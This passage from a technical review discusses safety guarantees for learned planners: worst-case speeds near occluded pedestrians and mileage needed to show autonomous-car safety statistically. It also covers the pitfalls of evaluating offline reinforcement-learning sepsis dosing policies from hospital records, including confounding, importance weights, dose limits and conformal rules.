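For a person the sensors cannot see, a worst-case guarantee has to come from the car's speed. Suppose a van stands beside the lane and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. The car takes half a second to react, then brakes with deceleration $a$. If the pedestrian appears when the car is at distance $d$ from the crossing point, a car travelling at speed $v$ stops in time if

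$$0.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

Right next to the van, $d$ is almost zero and no useful speed satisfies this condition. But the pedestrian also needs time to reach the car's path. If the gap between the van and that path is $g$ and the pedestrian moves at no more than $p$, the car is already standing still when they arrive if

$$0.5+\frac{v}{a}\le\frac{g}{p}$$

Meeting either condition is enough. The table gives the highest safe speed in kilometres per hour for a gap of 1.5 metres, assuming the braking rates used earlier. Each row adds one possibility to the disturbance set of the row above.

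| Disturbance set | 20 m before the van | 10 m before | Beside the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, pedestrian walks at up to 1.5 m/s | 52 | 33 | 14 |
| Wet road as well | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Ice as well | 29 | 19 | 4 |
| Pedestrian may run at 3 m/s as well | 29 | 19 | 0 |

In the last row, the pedestrian can reach the car's path before the car begins to brake. The car must not pass the van until it can see behind it or has moved further away. With a gap of 3 metres, it could pass at 4 kilometres per hour.

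A short sensing range has the same effect as the van. If fog hides pedestrians until they are 10 metres away, the 10-metre column applies everywhere. *Dynamic High-Order Control Barrier Functions with Diffuser for Safety-Critical Trajectory Planning* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds a barrier function to a diffusion planner for intersections without traffic lights. The planner includes vehicles within 8 metres. At that range, a car travelling on a dry road with a half-second reaction time could stop for a stationary obstacle if its speed was at most 29 kilometres per hour. The limit would be lower for an oncoming vehicle.

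If faster replanning cuts the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, the safe speed beside the van in the first row rises from 14 to 23 kilometres per hour.

Few drivers would tolerate a car that crawls past every parked van, so planners usually weigh the danger instead of excluding it. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, use a diffusion model to predict other road users, while a rule-based planner drives. The model makes one set of normal predictions and another that it steers towards a collision with the car's plan. The planner then averages the cost over both:

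$$(1-w)\,\mathbb E_{\text{normal}}[\text{cost}]+w\,\mathbb E_{\text{adversarial}}[\text{cost}]$$

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 5 for slowing down. If the normal predictions contain a collision once in 10,000 cases, the expected penalty for keeping speed is 0.1, so the car doesn't slow down. With a weight of $w=0.02$ on adversarial predictions that always contain a collision, the expected penalty for keeping speed rises to about 20, so the car slows down.

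Zhao and Soatto prefer this average to the worst case or CVaR, which can give no weight to ordinary behaviour and make a car too cautious to be useful. Their compromise is sensible, but $w$ is a setting and not a measured probability, so the method does not bound the risk of a collision. It changes the predictions only for road users already in the scene, so an engineer would have to add an imaginary pedestrian in the parked van example.

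### How many miles without a death

If nobody can prove that a car is safe in every situation, its developer might try to show statistically that it kills no more people than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles the car would have to drive without a death to show this. It treats each mile as an independent trial, as in the earlier bound for test episodes without a failure. The human rate at that time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

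The US road safety agency's latest full-year figure is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10, so the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence is

$$n\approx\frac{2.996}{1.10\times10^{-8}}\approx272\text{ million miles}$$

or about 438 million kilometres, without a single death. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need more than 12 years. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 431 million miles. By comparison, all 220 Bench2Drive routes together are about 33 kilometres long, or 21 miles, though each contains a dangerous situation that ordinary miles rarely do.

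The result depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. More recent rates are lower. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half. In 2025, however, the rate was higher in the second half than in the first, so the full-year figure is a better basis for comparison.

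| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | 0.47 | 637 million |
| New Mexico, 2025 | 1.59 | 188 million |

A fleet that drives only in one state should meet that state's benchmark, and one that avoids snow and motorways should be compared with the human rate in the same conditions. The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is correct, but with the blog's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, it increases the required distance by only 9 per cent, to about 297 million miles.

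A car exactly as safe as human drivers would also probably fail this test, since it has only a 5 per cent chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be about 58 times safer. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate that a fleet must drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

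Few fleets would keep the same software for 12 years, and each new version makes the miles already driven a weaker guide to future risk. *Driving to Safety* also ignores everything a developer knows before the first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the existing evidence. Injury rates are easier to measure than death rates. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

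### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that dangerous events are so infrequent that most data contain almost no information about them. This "curse of rarity" is why testing requires the enormous mileage above, and it also makes training difficult because the few informative examples get lost in the noise from all the others.

A network learns by averaging gradients over training examples, where each gradient is the direction in which that example would change the network's parameters. Suppose one driving scene in a million is dangerous and every dangerous scene pushes a certain parameter up by 1. Each ordinary scene pushes it up or down by 1 at random, so ordinary scenes cancel out on average and the true average push is one millionth. In a batch of 1,000 scenes, the random error of the average is about 0.03, or 30,000 times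 the true average, and there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the batch contains no dangerous scene.

The developer needs $10^{12}$ scenes to bring the error down to the size of the signal. A million would be enough if the developer could recognise the dangerous scenes and set the contribution of all others to zero. Liu and Feng prove more generally that if dangerous events make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, and their gradients are typically as large as those of ordinary data, ignoring the ordinary data reduces the variance by at least a factor of $1/\rho$.

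Deciding which scenes to keep is difficult. According to Liu and Feng, the network must learn both from crashes and from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recorded crash may begin with many seconds of uninformative driving. Rare-event simulation can supply dangerous cases, but its weights become unreliable in long scenes with many road users.

BridgeGuard avoids part of the problem by training its obstacle network on positions that no expert driver visited. A position inside another car can easily be labelled unsafe without anyone having crashed there. With ten training positions per scene, taking them from standard trajectories instead of the expert's path raised the average success rate from 70.23 to 72.73 per cent. Using 20 positions from two such trajectories raised it to 75.23 per cent. This method works for the geometry of obstacles, but it does not teach the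 network how often a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

### From benchmarks to public roads

Bosch Research employees co-wrote *BridgeGuard*. Researchers from the carmaker Xiaomi EV co-wrote *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a driving policy and tests it on NAVSIM. Company involvement does not show that any car on sale plans its movements this way. Pei and colleagues list validation in real traffic as future work.

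A fleet's crash record is evidence about diffusion planning only if the company documents that a diffusion or flow-matching model plans its cars' movements. A general statement that it uses diffusion would not be enough, since the model might only predict the movements of other road users, as in Zhao and Soatto's system, or generate scenes for a simulator. The record also reflects the performance of the whole car. A separate emergency brake can prevent a collision after the planner fails, and a missed detection can cause a crash even though the planner worked as designed.

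Safety rules can likewise apply to a component that works alongside the planner. A US standard requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, and NHTSA estimates that it would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully phased in. Potter reports that the agency has postponed the deadline by two years. A car that meets the standard can brake automatically whatever software is driving, but compliance is not evidence that the planner chooses safe trajectories. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and they recommend regulations designed to change as the technology and testing methods develop.

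## Medical decision-making

A treatment policy repeatedly chooses a patient's drugs and doses. Researchers can't let an untested policy treat thousands of patients the way they let a planner drive thousands of simulated cars. Most evidence therefore comes from records of patients treated by doctors, and researchers have to estimate how those patients would have fared on doses they never received.

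### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Much of this research concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. But excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, cite studies that link high vasopressor doses to deaths and heart problems.

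Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, set up the problem in a typical way, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston:

- The patient state is a summary of 38 recorded features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and of their history.
- The dose is one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions.
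- The outcome is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so an average outcome reads as a survival percentage.
- In the standard version, the policy decides every four hours for up to 80 hours, so a patient faces up to 20 decisions.

### What diffusion models do in medicine

No published study seems to have tested a diffusion policy for dosing drugs, either on sepsis records or on patients. *Diffusion Policies with Offline and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Promoting Physical Activity* (Liu, Thiamwong and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest example, KANDI, which was trained on motion-sensor records from 134 people aged 61 to 89. KANDI chooses whether a person should be standing in a given minute, and it infers the reward from participants with a low risk of falling. The records come from a randomised trial of an exercise programme. Nobody received KANDI's recommendations, which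 its developers present as a basis for designing a future trial.

Other medical studies use diffusion models for tasks other than choosing treatments. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses them to produce synthetic training data, according to its abstract. *A Diffusion-Based Method for Learning the Multi-Outcome Distribution of Medical Treatments* (2025) predicts outcomes for patients on ventilators.

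In *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use diffusion to model how a patient's state and reward respond to a dose, then estimate the long-term value of each dose. They prove that the error of this estimate shrinks as the number of records grows, but the rate depends heavily on the number of variables. With 38 state variables, two drugs and a smoothness index of 1, halving the bound on the error requires $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as many records. They also prove that no method can guarantee a rate that would require fewer than $2^{42}$, or about four trillion, times as many.

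The sepsis policies discussed below use offline learning methods other than diffusion. A diffusion policy would have one advantage over many of them because it can output an exact dose instead of a dose level. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) found that converting levels back into exact ventilator settings causes a distribution shift, which can take the policy into situations where its predictions are very uncertain.

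Simulated patients allow a policy to act in closed loop. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) fitted neural networks to sepsis records and tested standard reinforcement learning methods on the resulting simulator, which has six state variables and three continuous treatments. A simulator fitted to hospital records can reproduce their biases. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) describes another simulator of this kind and warns against using it to draw conclusions about treatments for actual patients.

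### Estimating survival from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of a new policy $\pi$ from patients whom doctors treated under their own policy $\mu$. If a patient's history consists of states $s_t$ and doses $a_t$, its probability under $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The probability under $\mu$ has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels every term that describes the patient's body, and leaves the importance weight

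$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The weighted average of the recorded outcomes, $\sum w_iG_i/\sum w_i$, estimates the average outcome under the new policy. This requires no model of the disease, but it requires $\mu$, which Sun and Tang estimate from the doses doctors gave to similar patients.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors choose that dose with probability 0.8 at each of 20 decisions. A single disagreement makes the weight of a history zero. The fraction of histories that match throughout is

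$$0.8^{20}\approx0.0115$$

Sun and Tang's test set contains about 2,757 hospital stays, so only about 32 would count. Each has a weight of 1/0.0115, or about 87. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted patients would be as informative, is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{(32\times87)^2}{32\times87^2}=32$$

About 5.9 per cent of the patients died under their doctors' care. Even if all 32 matching patients survived, the 95 per cent upper bound on the new policy's death rate would be 8.9 per cent, so a test set of this size couldn't show that the policy was better than the doctors.

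Sun and Tang reduce this problem by evaluating a modified policy that follows the doctors' estimated habits 10 per cent of the time, and by capping large weights. The table gives their results for policies that they trained and tested with the same time step.

| Time between decisions | Decisions in 80 hours | Effective sample size | Estimated survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% |
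| 2 hours | 40 | 81 | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 162 | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% |
| 8 hours | 10 | 306 | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% |

The doctors' survival rate was 94.1 per cent, which lies inside all four intervals. On validation data, the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated survival rates close to 100 per cent, so choosing policies by their estimates is risky. If a policy matches only 16 patients and is no better than the doctors, there is a 38 per cent chance that all 16 survived.

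For a diffusion policy, an analyst would also have to estimate $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, for example by drawing many doses for each state and counting how many fall into each dose level. If every ratio is 5 per cent too high, the weight of a history with 20 decisions is 2.7 times its correct value.

Another approach learns a model of long-term outcomes and averages its predictions. Its intervals are narrow, but they can fail to account for the model's errors. For the four-hour policy, Sun and Tang report an estimate of 95.30 per cent with an interval from 95.37 to 95.66, which does not contain the estimate.

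The choice of evaluation method can change which policy looks best. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, 2025) reports estimated mortality 78 per cent below that of the doctors. In Sun and Tang's patients, such a reduction would cut the death rate from 5.9 to 1.3 per cent. An effect that large should raise doubts about the estimate before the policy is credited. Yan also proves that the policy stays in regions that the data support, but the proof cannot correct misleading data.

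### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients also die most often, so an effective treatment can look harmful, a problem called confounding by severity. For example, 1,000 patients might have identical records even though 500 of them are severely ill in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but the database doesn't record.

| Group | Death rate without treatment | Death rate with treatment | Share that doctors treat |
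|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Mildly ill | 6% | 4% | 10% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 137 die (27.4 per cent), compared with 47 of the 500 untreated patients (9.4 per cent). A policy trained on these records would withhold the treatment, and off-policy evaluation would estimate its death rate at 9.4 per cent. The real death rate would be 23 per cent if no one received the treatment and 17 per cent if everyone did. The effective sample size of 500 is adequate, and a million more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

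Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found signs of confounding bias in data from 21,189 intensive care stays. Their method estimated about the same value for a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluids as for the doctors' policy. It also classified 69.9 per cent of the doctors' decisions as inferior with 99 per cent confidence. The confidence level accounts only for random variation in the data, not for confounding. They reduced the bias by grouping similar patients, using features that correlate with treatment and outcome. This helps only if the database contains the relevant features.

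Confounding also weakens a popular check, whether patients do better when their doctors happened to agree with the policy. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones, and presents this as support for its policy. But in the example above, a policy that never treats anyone would pass the same check, because the untreated patients were mostly mildly ill.

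*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a further concern, that among the sickest patients common treatments look poor because many patients die anyway, while a rare treatment may have a high estimated value by chance. If 60 per cent of such patients survive whatever the dose, four patients on a rare dose will all survive 13 per cent of the time. With ten rare doses, each given to four patients, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one dose has no deaths, and a policy that maximises estimated survival will choose such a dose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) advised against relying on its policy for patients with severe organ failure.

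### Missing treatments and the time step

Most of these policies choose only fluids and vasopressors. If doctors start antibiotics at the same time as extra fluid, and the database or the model leaves out the antibiotics, the fluid appears to have caused the recovery. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added hydrocortisone and divided vasopressors into three classes, which fills some of these gaps but leaves fewer patients for each combination of treatments.

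Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, asked three intensive care consultants what they would have given the patients in ten records. In 13 per cent of the cases, the patient had received a fluid dose outside the range that any of the three considered plausible. One possible reason is an intervention that the records do not show.

Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in the first hour and a vasopressor restores it in the second, a four-hour summary gives the average pressure and the maximum dose, but doesn't show whether the pressure fell before or after the drug was given. Sun and Tang partly avoid this problem by pairing the measurements from each window with the treatment in the next one, but this introduces a delay.

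Shorter time steps preserve the order of events but require more decisions. With 80 hourly decisions, the policy would have to agree with doctors 94.6 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent, for the same 1.15 per cent of histories to match throughout. Hospitals also don't repeat every test each hour, so the number of missing values rose when *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024) converted records to hourly steps.

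### A safe set for a patient

An engineer can define a robot's safe set by its distance to an obstacle. The closest equivalent in medicine is a range of blood glucose levels. *Data-Driven Robust Reinforcement Learning Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023) counts 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre as normal and anything below 50 as severely low. But proving safety also requires knowing how the patient will respond to insulin, which varies with meals, exercise and the person. In several examples in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a model built without knowledge of glucose metabolism changed the dose in the wrong direction.

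A controller also cannot halt a patient's physiology the way it can halt a robot. The feeding robot with the PACS filter can stop when a person comes too close, but insulin keeps working after the pump stops. A backup for low glucose therefore needs sugar or another drug, and someone to give it.

In sepsis, it is unclear even how to define the safe set. Guidelines recommend an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg. Many patients in shock start treatment below this, so a proof that the system never leaves the safe set does not apply to them. A patient above the target can still die of organ failure, and a vasopressor can raise the pressure while harming the heart. Wang, Kawano and colleagues instead monitor blood lactate as a safety measure, but normal lactate doesn't guarantee survival either.

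### Limits on the dose

A limit on the dose is much easier to guarantee. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) treats vasopressor doses above 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per minute, and sudden changes in dose, as unsafe. Software can enforce the first limit by clipping any dose above it, but as with a robot's commands, limiting the action does not guarantee a safe outcome.

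Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre, and the software allows at most two units at a time. Two units would bring a patient at 250 down to 170, which is normal. The software would also allow that dose at 120, where it would bring the patient down to 40, which is dangerously low. The same dose would bring a patient twice as sensitive to insulin from 200 to 40.

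Limits on each dose also do not limit the total. A maximum of one litre of fluid per four-hour step still allows 20 litres in 80 hours. A limit on sudden changes can delay urgent treatment. If the vasopressor dose may rise by only 0.1 per step, raising it from 0 to 0.5 takes five steps, or 20 hours.

### Conformal treatment rules

Conformal methods can limit harm without a model of the body. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider a choice between treating and not treating, with an outcome $Y$ of 1 for good and 0 for bad. Let $Y(1)$ be the outcome a patient would have with treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. Their rule $\hat\pi$ guarantees that

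$$P\big(\hat\pi(X)=1\ \text{ and }\ Y(1)<Y(0)\big)\le\alpha$$

where $X$ contains the patient's recorded characteristics. In words, the probability that the rule treats a patient who would have done better without treatment is at most $\alpha$.

No record shows the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so nobody can directly count how many patients a treatment harmed. Jin and Egami use partial evidence instead. For example, if a treated patient survived, the treatment did not turn survival into death. Their method compares a new patient's score with scores from suitable past cases and recommends treatment only if the evidence against harm is strong enough.

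The proof assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would respond. A randomised trial ensures this by design, but the hidden severity in the earlier example violates this assumption. With ordinary hospital records, the guarantee holds only approximately, and only if this assumption is true and the analyst correctly models either the doctors' choices or the patients' outcomes.

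Even in a perfect trial, the guarantee limits only the average rate of harm. With $\alpha=0.05$, the rule may harm 50 of 1,000 new patients on average. If it treats only 100 of them, half of those it treats could be harmed. The rule would also satisfy the guarantee if the treatment killed everyone in a subgroup making up 5 per cent of patients and harmed nobody else. The rule covers only one decision, so over 20 decisions the 5 per cent limits add up to 100 per cent, which would allow every patient to be harmed at least once.

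*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) proposes a method that recommends a set of treatments when the data cannot show which of two treatments is better. One version of the method uses conformal prediction. A diffusion policy can also propose several doses for the same patient, but the variety in its samples reflects the doses doctors gave and is not evidence that those doses work equally well.

### Evidence before use on patients

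*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration allows developers of insulin controllers to use the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator in place of animal tests. The simulator does not replace human trials. In the paper's experiments, a simulated run ended early only if glucose left the range from 10 to 1,000 milligrams per decilitre. A completed run could therefore include hours below 50, so developers must report the time spent at such levels to demonstrate safety.

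The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* calls for prospective validation of learned dosing policies, meaning tests on new patients under a plan fixed in advance, before hospitals deploy them. Li and colleagues propose an intermediate step called shadow mode, in which software and doctors assess the same patient history but the software's recommendation is not used to treat the patient. In their small pilot, the consultants' answers were compatible with the new policy's vasopressor dose 64 per cent of the time, with the recorded dose 70 per cent of the time, and with an older policy's dose 47 per cent of the time. Shadow mode can catch absurd doses before patients receive them, but it measures agreement with experts rather than survival.

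A randomised trial would measure survival directly and remove the confounding. Sun and Tang's four-hour policy has an estimated survival rate of 94.9 per cent, compared with 94.1 for the doctors. If that difference is real, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would need about 12,000 patients in each group.
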